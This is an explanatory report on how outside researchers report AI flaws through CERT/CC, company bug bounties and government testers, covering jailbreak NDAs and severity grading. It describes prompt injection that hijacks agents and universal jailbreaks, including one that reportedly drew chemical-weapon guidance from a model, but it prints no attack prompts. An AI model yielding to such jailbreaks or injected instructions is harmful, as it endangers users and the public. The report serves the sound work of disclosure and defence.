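# How outside parties report AI vulnerabilities and incidents through response teams, threat-intelligence companies and industry groups

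## How security flaws are reported, and what changes when the flaw is in an AI system

Outsiders sometimes find flaws in an AI system before its developer does. A customer, academic or security firm may discover, for example, that a chatbot leaks private data or that its refusals can be bypassed. The finder then has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them, and when the public should know. Software engineers have faced the same decision for decades, and they handle it through coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, and it is made public once a fix exists or an agreed time has run out.

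The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University (CERT/CC) has coordinated the disclosure of security flaws among many vendors since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD* (coordinated vulnerability disclosure). *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) notes that US civilian agencies must have disclosure policies and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to run a CVD process. AI companies inherited these practices and rules, but how much of them fits AI products is still in dispute.

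### One bug, six stages

Security teams commonly divide the handling of a flaw into six stages: discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response. These stages appear in the *Computer Security Incident Response Team (CSIRT) Services Framework* (2019) from FIRST, the international association of incident response teams.

The researcher Johnny Yu found a vulnerability in Secret Server, a product in which companies keep their most sensitive passwords. Yu, the finder, began trying to reach Delinea, the vendor, on 12 February. The next step should have been report intake, which requires little work from the vendor. FIRST expects the receiving team to check that its advertised inbox works, acknowledge the report and tell the reporter what will happen. The trade news site SecurityWeek reported that, according to Yu's timeline, Delinea ignored nearly all of his attempts.

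In the analysis stage, somebody confirms that the flaw is real, traces its cause and works out a fix. If the fix will take a long time, a workaround such as switching off the affected feature may have to suffice until then. The vendor does much of this work because it knows the code. Yu heard nothing, so could not tell whether anyone had started the analysis.

A finder in that position can turn to a coordinator, as Yu did with CERT/CC. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes the procedure. If CERT/CC accepts a report, it tries to contact the vendor and plans to publish 45 days after the first attempt, or on another date negotiated with the reporter. If the vendor answers, CERT/CC helps to develop and test patches and to notify downstream vendors, whose own products contain the flawed one. If the vendor doesn't answer, CERT/CC still tries to alert downstream vendors,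 sends the original vendor a reminder, and publishes. Yu got no further through CERT/CC than he had with his own messages.

Disclosure came on 12 April, when Yu published the technical details and code that demonstrated the attack. Delinea quickly gave customers indicators of compromise, the traces that show whether someone has tried to exploit the flaw, and patched its cloud services. On 14 April it announced a patch for the version that customers run on their own machines. Those customers were protected only once they installed the patch, which is the last stage, response. FIRST's *Computer Security Incident Response Team CSIRT Services* (2024), a later text of the same framework, assigns this stage mostly to IT departments and system owners. Delinea handled it for the cloud services, as both vendor and deployer.

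After two months of near-silence, patches came within days of publication. This timing strongly suggests that publication caused the patches, though it does not prove it.

### Why there are deadlines

Without a deadline for disclosure, a vendor could keep a finder quiet forever by doing nothing. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* warns that a leak becomes more likely as more parties join a case and as the embargo lengthens, and that if one person can find a flaw, somebody else can too. While the flaw stays secret, customers use a vulnerable product without knowing it. An equally real concern is that announcing a problem before anyone can do anything about it may simply help attackers.

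Disclosure deadlines vary widely in length because each is a compromise between giving the vendor time to fix a flaw and warning the people it affects. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline is negotiable, while the security company VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a 120-day deadline with no extensions. CERT/CC treats evidence that attackers are already using a flaw as a strong reason to publish sooner. Researchers accused Fortinet, a maker of network security equipment, of disclosing a vulnerability late and showing little urgency until attacks were under way. One of them told CyberScoop that "obscurity hurts defenders more than it impedes attackers."

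### Who passes the information on, and under what labels

A computer security incident response team (CSIRT) receives reports of security problems and helps handle them for a defined group, such as a company, a research network or a country. Vendors often have a separate team for the security of the products they sell. Few CSIRTs cover all six stages. FIRST gives the example of a team that learns of new vulnerabilities and sends its members advisories but does not help develop or install the fixes.

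Threat-intelligence companies gather information about who is attacking, what methods they use and what traces they leave, and often sell it to defenders by subscription. A CSIRT may first hear of a vulnerability through these subscriptions, which reach only a limited group. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) instead limits access to its members, which are firms in one sector, such as banking, that exchange threat intelligence with each other.

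A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a public reference number for one specific vulnerability. It lets what the CVE Program calls "multiple parties" be confident they are discussing the same flaw, but it does not indicate how urgent the flaw is. The programme authorises certain organisations, called numbering authorities, to assign the identifiers. Delinea's flaw did not yet have one when SecurityWeek wrote about it.

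The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which FIRST maintains, uses colour labels to show how far recipients may share information. TLP:RED restricts it to the individual recipients, while TLP:CLEAR sets no limit. The joint guidance *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which urges suppliers to publish their reporting rules, is labelled TLP:CLEAR.

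### Four words that decide who takes a report

Outside the specialist literature, people use "flaw", "vulnerability", "incident" and "jailbreak" almost interchangeably. But the word they choose when filing a report can determine whether anyone accepts it.

A flaw is the broadest of the four. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a policy, explicit or implicit, on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. This is close to CERT/CC's definition of a software vulnerability, which covers only security policies. Suppose an independent auditor has certified a model as free of demographic bias, and a user then finds that it is biased against a group the auditor never examined. This is a flaw that the people affected would want to know about, but no attacker is involved, so the report is outside the scope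 of a channel that takes only vulnerabilities, such as CERT/CC's. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, has a wider scope.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. GitLab, a platform where programmers store and build their code, had one that attackers could exploit through text fed to a language model. An outside researcher reported it through GitLab's existing bug bounty, a scheme that pays for such reports. CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, published an entry that looks like the entry for any other software bug, with a weakness category, a credit to the finder and a list of affected versions.

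An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred. If a support chatbot gives one customer's records to another, the disclosure is an incident and the weakness that allowed it is a vulnerability. In Longpre and colleagues' comparison of twelve reporting systems, CERT/CC's form is for vulnerabilities, while the form they examined at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is for security incidents, so a case like this can need two reports.

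A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, is an input or method that makes a model do what its developer meant it to refuse. Whether a report of one is accepted depends heavily on which programme receives it. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to apply to search for a single prompt that would defeat ten biological and chemical safety questions. Another vendor's ordinary security programme might not accept the same finding. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that jailbreaks are among the issues AI vendors most commonly declare out of scope.

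### Flaws in AI, and flaws that AI finds

Much of what people in 2026 call AI vulnerability disclosure concerns ordinary software bugs that an AI has discovered, rather than flaws in AI systems. Such a bug is still in a particular version of a particular program, and the vendor can still patch it.

The volume of reports has grown. More than 700 people registered for a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July, and some of them described receiving ten times as many reports as before, including duplicates and false positives. Several noted that wrong reports now look as professional as right ones. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) stresses that finding a bug, writing a working demonstration, reproducing the bug and patching it are separate capabilities, and that a model may have one without the others. The CVE Program has also drawn up a trial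 scheme, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, under which leading AI companies could assign identifiers to the flaws their models find. If the supplier is not a numbering authority, the AI company may assign an identifier and publish after 72 hours, provided no other authority has done so.

The large volume of machine-written bug reports affects the handling of AI flaws mainly because some of the same people deal with both. A coordinator with a backlog of these reports has less time for an unusual report about a chatbot.

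### What changes when the flaw is in the model

An ordinary bug usually either reproduces or doesn't, but a language model may respond differently to the same input each time, so a report about its behaviour has to say how often the behaviour occurs. For example, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports that an attacker's text can hijack a user's AI agent only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time.

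That threshold is hard to apply because a small number of tries can give a misleading success rate. Suppose a hijack works 40% of the time, which is below the threshold. A finder who tries it ten times still has about a 37% chance of seeing five or more successes and reporting it in good faith. With a hundred tries, the chance of that mistake drops to about 3%. Chance can also mislead the vendor's staff when they repeat the test, so two honest parties can disagree about whether a flaw meets the threshold unless both say how many times they tried.

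Not every failure counts as a flaw. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. Everybody expects it to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is nearly useless. Even thousands of misses may lead only to some new training data. A report of a simple way to get any message past the filter is much more useful. Some outputs are serious enough that a developer would regard even one as unacceptable. Finders and vendors have to judge where a failure falls in this range, which they rarely have to argue about at such length in ordinary CVD.

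Once the parties agree that an AI system has a flaw, the vendor can retrain the model, change its architecture, redefine its purpose, or put a filter in front of it, but these options are less straightforward than a software patch. Some years ago, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University concluded that patches for machine-learning vulnerabilities often work only partly, and are expensive or significantly reduce performance. It expected responsibility to shift from vendors towards users as a result. CSET also thought that attacks on such systems were too brittle to be of much practical use, which is less convincing now that language models are built into products like GitLab. Its conclusion about patches has held up. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI as arguing that model security issues are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly."

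Partial fixes undermine coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). The finder keeps the flaw secret until a fix is out, because publishing it after that does little harm. If the fix is a filter that catches most versions of an attack, publishing on the agreed day may still teach readers the versions it misses, and waiting longer may never remove that risk.

Hosting adds another difficulty. The GitLab entry lists the affected releases, so customers can check their own. Most consumer models run on the developer's servers, where users cannot see the version and the developer can replace it at any time. Cattell and colleagues observe that once the developer has dealt with a problem, nobody outside can reproduce it, so the finder cannot show later that the report was right. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how it was accessed and the user's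 location, yet most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

Some flaws are transferable, meaning they work on systems from several companies. Software has a similar problem when many products contain the same faulty library, and CERT/CC's guide cautions that direct contact between every pair of parties does not scale. Ten parties make 45 pairs. A library's maintainers can repair the common component, but a jailbreak that works on rival models may have no common component to repair. Companies that receive AI flaw reports do not by default pass them to one another, so the finder has to write to each. When a product is built on another company's model, the finder may also be unable to tell whether the flaw is in the product or the model.

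The last difference is what counts as damage. To qualify for a CVE identifier, a weakness must harm a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that someone can read or change what they shouldn't, or knock the component out of service. Many complaints about AI involve none of these. Piao and colleagues examined about 320 publicly recorded incidents involving AI vendors and classified 26% as discrimination and toxicity and 15% as misinformation. The database they used relies heavily on press reports, which probably inflates the share of newsworthy incidents, but harms outside the CVE definition would be a large category even without that bias.

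Even attacks on models fit the definition poorly. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a jailbroken model is performing inference as designed, much as a database works as designed when a careless website lets a stranger query it. NVIDIA would give any CVE identifier to the application that failed to control access. It makes one possible exception, for a model deliberately sabotaged through its training data, because the compromised file is specific and can be tracked. Past practice has been less consistent. Proofpoint's email protection received a CVE identifier for a weakness in its machine-learning model, but Cylance's malware detector, which researchers also learned to fool, received only a published note from CERT/CC.

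### Whether AI needs a process of its own

As a thought experiment, Spring and Householder (2021), both of CERT/CC, supposed that machine learning flaws did receive CVE identifiers, then went through the six stages to see what would have to change. One obstacle near the start was that academics knew a good deal about such flaws but had no clear way to report them outside their community.

Cattell and colleagues propose a parallel system called coordinated flaw disclosure. The developer would publish an extended model card, a document that states what the model is for and where its limits lie, and a flaw would be any unexpected behaviour outside that intent and scope. Automated checks would help to reproduce reports. An independent panel would settle disputes, because a vendor could otherwise dismiss a valid complaint by insisting that the system is performing within its normal error rate.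 The obvious weakness is that the developer writes the card and could make it narrow enough to exclude almost everything. The proposal partly addresses this by letting the scope grow to include common uses that the developer had not foreseen. It had not yet been piloted when it was published.

Others doubt that any of this is necessary. They hold what Piao and colleagues call the outcome-oriented view, that whether a failure violated a security property matters more than how it happened. A command that leaks customers' data is a vulnerability whether it passes through a database or a language model, and the vendor should pay to fix it either way. The GitLab case supports this view, as does the finding that vendors are most willing to accept AI flaws when their policies describe them by the security goal at stake. Similarly, an expert workshop that CSET convened with Stanford's cyber policy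 centre in July 2022 recommended that practitioners experiment with extending existing cybersecurity processes to AI. In support of the outcome-oriented view, Piao and colleagues add that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the spelling in an abusive letter. On this view, AI is new in how much harm people expect the company that makes it to prevent.

Judging a flaw by its outcome seems right for data leaks and hijacked agents, and it spares finders a separate procedure. But it settles only whether a report should be accepted. A leak that occurs in four out of ten attempts, on a hosted model that changed last night, is just as hard to confirm once everyone agrees it is a vulnerability. A test based on security properties also gives finders nowhere to report a biased model, or a jailbreak that produces dangerous instructions without involving anyone's data.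 Whether those reports are considered depends on what each AI company has chosen to accept.

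## Reporting straight to the AI company

The simplest way to report a flaw in an AI system is to write to the company that built it, though many AI companies have no inbox for such reports. The message goes to people who can retrain the model or change its filters, and nobody else has to learn the details. An intermediary adds delay and means more people know about the flaw, so it is worth involving only if it can do something that direct reporting can't.

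### What 264 companies put in writing

Piao and colleagues, at the University of Edinburgh, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found no reporting channel for 96 of them, or 36%. Another 21 gave only a contact address or something similar. About 16% took reports without paying for them, and 40% ran a bounty. The researchers chose the vendors from Gartner, a market research firm that lists AI products in nine categories, and left out businesses that only install a chatbot on their website or sell AI consulting. They searched bounty platforms, search engines, company websites and security.txt files, in which a site's owner can state where to send reports.

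Only 48 companies, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The researchers split the AI-related text of those policies into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. To check consistency, two researchers separately sorted the same random sample of 100 passages. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (a score that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement), and one researcher sorted the rest.

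All nine policies that mentioned access to data accepted reports of it. Ten of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks a model, accepted reports of it. Only three of 11 accepted reports of jailbreaks, and one of seven accepted reports of hallucinations. These counts are small, so if one company changed its policy on jailbreaks, the acceptance rate would move by nine percentage points.

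The most common reasons companies gave for rejecting reports of AI flaws were that the flaws had no demonstrable security impact (eight companies) or were expected behaviour (seven). Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a fair reason for an account-security team to decline the report, but a poor one if the user is asking for instructions to hurt somebody else.

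Model providers are more likely than average to have a reporting channel. Only 8% lacked one, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms. The gap matters most for products built on another company's model, because the company that receives the report may be unable to fix the flaw. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies forward reports to the model's developer or name the developer so that finders can write to it.

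A company's policy is a weak guide to how it will handle a report. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does not mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy, yet it has patched a prompt injection flaw. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, gives finders an address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025 the researcher Rich Barton-Cooper wrote to it about a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that he received only an automated response.

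### Where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google send a report

The Edinburgh survey runs to August 2025, and all three companies have changed their programmes since then.

OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty accepts reports of conventional vulnerabilities. Under a November 2025 policy, OpenAI assigns CVE identifiers to security flaws that outsiders find in its products (OpenAI, 2025). A year later it raised the rewards steeply, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns a base payment of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000 before bonuses.

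In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause harm but do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. The journalist Tom Quinn put its top reward at $7,500. Staff on the safety and security programmes can pass reports to each other, so a finder who picks the wrong one should not have to start again. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI may reward a flaw outside its listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix.

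OpenAI takes reports of universal jailbreaks that produce biological threat information through a private programme, whose participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) initially set a June application deadline and offered $25,000 to the first person to get past the safeguards on all five test questions with a single prompt. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme continuous and doubled the reward.

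Anthropic divides reports in much the same way. In May 2026 it closed its earlier disclosure programme and moved reports to a public bounty on HackerOne, a platform that runs such schemes for companies. The new bounty covers infrastructure and code, and Anthropic asks finders to email jailbreaks to a separate address. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, gives a different address for jailbreaks. The company's security.txt file still directed finders to that policy in mid-2026. Someone who reads both pages can't tell which inbox the right team watches.

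Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, also private, covers universal biology jailbreaks. Accepted participants receive a set of harmful questions and free access to a model with the latest filters. The top reward is $35,000, up from the $25,000 offered in 2025 in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. People outside the programme can report what they find through a form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page. In July 2026 Anthropic added a programme for jailbreaks that make its model Claude Fable 5 help with cyberattacks.

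Google launched its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. It covers issues in which interaction with a generative AI system is integral to the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Rogue actions and theft of sensitive data qualify, but jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues do not, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google probably pays for what an injected instruction achieves, not for the injection itself. An earlier Google scheme received more than 140 reports about generative AI in its first year, and about one in six led to a mitigation, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. That was similar to the rate for Google's bounties as a whole.

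| Programme | What it accepts | Top reward | Who can take part | Terms from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Public, by application | OpenAI, March 2026; Quinn |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal biology jailbreaks | $50,000 | Selected applicants, under an NDA | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal biology jailbreaks | $35,000 | Selected applicants, under an NDA | Anthropic, May 2026 |
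| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks | None | Anyone, without an NDA | Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026 |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Rogue actions, data theft, model theft and similar | $30,000 with multipliers | Public | Infosecurity Magazine, October 2025 |

OpenAI pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for a security flaw, which is more than three times what it pays for a universal biology jailbreak. But of the 13 companies in Piao and colleagues' study that priced AI flaws separately, nine paid more for them than for most conventional flaws of similar severity.

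A company can also close its own channel. Arntz (2026), in *Google pauses open source bug bounty program after rise in AI submissions*, reported that Google froze product vulnerability reports to its open-source software bounty in October 2026 because of a flood of AI-generated submissions. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, relayed the companies' complaint that badly researched reports make real vulnerabilities harder to identify. The freeze concerned ordinary software, not Google's AI models. Anthropic has kept its bounty open but requires a working demonstration with every report, and it may close AI-written reports that prove false or purely theoretical.

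### What the finder has to keep quiet

In ordinary coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the finder stays silent only temporarily, but the NDAs for the biology programmes have no end date. Anthropic's NDA bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones," unless the company consents to publication. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they take part, but little else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote similar terms from OpenAI, covering "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications."

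Anthropic has milder terms for conventional vulnerabilities. It supports the finder's right to publish, asks only to coordinate the timing, and promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws to other companies. But the finder must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before telling anyone else about a flaw in its own systems, and the policy sets no deadline for that confirmation. Johnny Yu published after Delinea had ignored him for two months, which this rule alone would have prohibited. The policy also refers finders to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines, which may override this rule.

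Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave think the whole system for reporting jailbreaks is broken. Both find jailbreaks professionally. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety research non-profit, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers including OpenAI. They would benefit from better pay and more credit for this work, but they also know the reporting channels first-hand. They complain that many companies have no official route for reporting jailbreaks, that existing routes demand too much secrecy, and that each company grades the findings itself.

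They tried Google's in-product reporting, a thumbs-down button that lets the user label a response as unsafe. The user gets no acknowledgement and has no space to describe a method that works on many requests. Even Gleave, who has contacts at most of the big developers, finds that the companies listen but dispute how severe a problem is and set their own timetables for fixing it.

Their claim that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to send a biology jailbreak is too strong. Anthropic has a public form for exactly that, as well as the email address. But the form's page includes no commitment to reply, and a finder with Barton-Cooper's experience of SpaceXAI would reasonably want one.

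They also suggest that developers may deliberately ignore reports, because a written record of a known danger could help somebody sue them later. This is possible, but a short-staffed safety team would also leave reports unanswered, and the sender can't tell from one unanswered email which is the reason.

### Who decides how serious it is

Anthropic pays for biology jailbreaks on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric that participants do not see. In July 2026, it published a draft scale for cyberattack jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, which runs from 0 to 4. The framework scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily an attacker could obtain the method. The scores add up to a provisional level that assessors may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak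 gives attackers nothing new, the level is 0 regardless of the other factors.

A jailbreak's grade on this scale can fall without any change in the model. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. A jailbroken model that found it before anyone else would have scored highly, but the same output scores 0 today because every scanner detects it. A trusted reporter who keeps a method confidential also lowers its grade, because it can then score 0 for ease of discovery, while a public method gets full marks. This makes sense as a measure of present danger, but it could underrate a jailbreak that somebody less discreet will soon find.

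The framework followed a dispute over this kind of judgement. The US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch in June 2026 because of an alleged jailbreak. Anthropic showed the White House's report to Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty. She told *The Atlantic* that the experts behind the report had asked Fable to help find and patch bugs, and that this was "the model working as intended" for defence (quoted in Willison, 2026). She said Anthropic was not paying her. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* pointed out that jailbreak claims have no formal process comparable to CVE tracking, and predicted that such public arguments would continue.

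Anthropic's cyber programme is far more open than its biology one. Participants don't have to sign an NDA, may publish once they have agreed the timing, and may tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure after the Fable 5 suspension. The timing is consistent with that, but another possible reason is that defenders have many legitimate uses for information about cyberattacks, while very few people have a good reason to share a prompt that extracts bioweapon instructions.

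### Proposals for a better inbox

In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) published advice, AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, which discusses both bounty programmes and disclosure programmes for safeguard bypasses. The two organisations wanted to see how far the NCSC's existing guidance on software disclosure would apply to AI. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, they drew partly on AISI's work judging a public contest to break AI agents.

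Much of the advice covers what a developer should do before inviting reports. It should have mature security processes, or it may mishandle what it receives. It should also review its safeguards internally, address the weaknesses it finds before launch, and define the scope clearly enough that participants know what counts as success. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* also relayed a warning that sorting and managing reports could take considerable resources, and that having a programme does not alone make a model safer. The two agencies left difficult questions open, including how to judge severity without knowing where a model is deployed, how to handle jailbreaks that transfer between models, and how public such programmes should be.

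Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose solutions to most of those problems. They want developers to publish their grading rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overrides the expert, its leadership should have to sign off, and the override should appear in published statistics. They would narrow the NDAs so that participants could warn governments and other affected developers, and could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They also want reporting to be open all year and cover more kinds of harm, and they want companies to routinely share jailbreak data with one another.

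For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would accept jailbreaks from outsiders, grade them, alert every affected developer at once under a limited embargo, and later pay and credit the finder. It would also publish how long each fix took.

The narrower NDA looks like the easiest of these to adopt, since a company could do it by changing a contract. OpenAI and Anthropic already have year-round reporting for biology. The clearinghouse is a bigger risk than its proposers acknowledge. It would hold working jailbreaks that nobody had fixed yet, making it an obvious target, and every developer it alerted could leak them too.

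### How much to publish

Suppose a finder has one prompt that gets dangerous biological instructions out of three companies' models. If she submits it to one company under an NDA, the other two may stay exposed, because it is unclear whether the NDA allows her to warn them. If she posts it on social media, all three companies learn of it at the same time as people who want to misuse it.

Publishing full details does more good for ordinary software than for a model. Delinea's customers had to install a patch and could search their own systems for signs of an attack, so they needed to know what was wrong. People who use a hosted chatbot can do neither. They gain something from knowing that a company received a serious report and took four months to act on it, but very little from seeing the prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret even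 after a fix, so they disagree with the companies less than their essay's title suggests.

Even a general description carries some risk. One of the two authors has worked on research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. A hint about which combination works could save an attacker most of the effort, particularly if the fix is partial. The finding can also be read as making secrecy rather pointless, since attackers can find their own jailbreaks.

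Permanent silence removes the threat of publication, which seems to have prompted Delinea to act. It may also drive finders elsewhere. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder may sell a jailbreak on the black market. Some legitimate companies buy flaws too. A reasonable compromise would end secrecy about the report's existence and the company's response after a set period, but let the prompt itself stay secret for much longer.

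### Permission to test

A finder who probes a company's systems without permission may break computer crime law, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. For someone testing for jailbreaks, the more immediate risk is that the developer will close their account, because asking a model for forbidden content generally breaches the developer's usage policy, whatever the motive.

Safe harbours are meant to remove some of this risk. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of the rest. These clauses may not cover testing the model, though. Anthropic, for example, promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its policy, and it decides what counts as good faith. It excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from the policy's scope but also invites reports of jailbreaks, so a researcher who reports one cannot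 be sure the promise applies. Anthropic also doesn't say in the policy whether she would keep her account, and no company's promise can bind a prosecutor or another company.

Participants in the private programmes have clearer permission to test, because Anthropic gives them a model on which it has authorised red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system fail. For biology, this permission comes only with the NDA, so a researcher who will not sign does not get it.

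### Testers with an invitation

Some outsiders get much more access. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models for OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary arrangements. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI's testing had revealed two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed both within one business day.

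That contrasts sharply with an automated reply from SpaceXAI, though the comparison is not entirely fair. The companies are different, security vulnerabilities in a product are easier to fix than a universal jailbreak, and companies choose which successes to announce. Still, CAISI already had a working relationship with the engineers, so it did not have to persuade a stranger to open its message.

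In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Under the terms in its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

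These evaluators have considerably more freedom to publish than participants in either company's biology bounty. How much more depends on what the company treats as confidential, and a working jailbreak would probably count as confidential under both agreements. Unlike these evaluators, a customer or academic who finds a flaw by chance still has to start with the public form or find somebody outside the company who will take the report.

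## CERT/CC: a coordination center that takes in AI flaws

A finder who wants someone outside the company to take the report can send it to CERT/CC, the oldest body of its kind, housed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI). Its original charter, as CERT/CC summarises it, was to help security experts communicate and to serve as a central point for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities. Johnny Yu went there because Delinea would not answer him. CERT/CC is also a good choice when a flaw affects several companies at once, as often happens in AI. In the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* (July 2026), Lauren McIlvenny, the SEI's technical director of threat analysis, observes that people often report an AI flaw to a single vendor without checking whether other companies' products share it.

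CERT/CC handles its cases on a platform called VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. Reports arrive through a public web form or through FLARE-AI, a newer form that can send one report to many recipients. Staff review each report and, if they take the case, notify the affected companies. The case record lists, for each company, the date CERT/CC notified it, any statement it made, and whether its product is affected. When the embargo ends, CERT/CC publishes these entries in a vulnerability note, which has a number starting with VU. As a numbering authority, CERT/CC can also assign a CVE identifier.

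### A memory leak in several makers' chips

On 16 January 2024 CERT/CC published a note on LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for AI. Researchers at the security firm Trail of Bits had found that on some GPUs one program could read data another had left in the chip's local memory, a small working area. Neural networks use this memory heavily, so the researchers believed many AI systems might be exposed, both in data centres and in small devices.

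The flaw was in AI infrastructure, but it was a conventional vulnerability, so the researchers could test each maker's hardware and get a clear answer. They found it on chips from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm and did not observe it on NVIDIA's.

Trail of Bits could have contacted three chip makers without help, but other organisations write the drivers, operating systems and programming libraries through which people use GPUs. CERT/CC expected a solution to need many of these organisations, including standards bodies. The Khronos Group, the consortium that maintains the OpenCL and Vulkan standards for programming GPUs, worked on the disclosure alongside the vendors. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-4969 hw* (2023), a ticket in the Linux company's bug tracker, is dated 4 December 2023, 43 days before the note came out, so at least one company downstream of the chip makers apparently had time to prepare.

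CERT/CC's note refers readers to information from Apple, AMD and Google, but not from Qualcomm, which it names as affected. The note does not name Google as an affected chip maker, and Google probably responded because its own products contain other companies' GPUs. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* rates the flaw as medium severity and announces a new operating mode for supported products. The mode prevents programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears the GPU's registers between programs, which presumably slows it somewhat.

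CERT/CC assigned the flaw one CVE identifier to cover all the makers, according to *CVE-2023-4969*, a record in the vulnerability database GCVE. The same identifier appears in AMD's bulletin and Red Hat's ticket, so someone who runs Red Hat's Linux on AMD hardware can tell that all three documents describe the same flaw, even though the title of AMD's bulletin doesn't include the name LeftoverLocals.

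The record contains much less about what happened afterwards. CERT/CC last updated its note the day after publishing it. Red Hat's ticket still had the status "new" when it was last modified in September 2025, twenty months later. The neglected ticket doesn't prove that customers are unprotected, but neither document shows how many are.

### What a CVE identifier would do to a machine learning flaw

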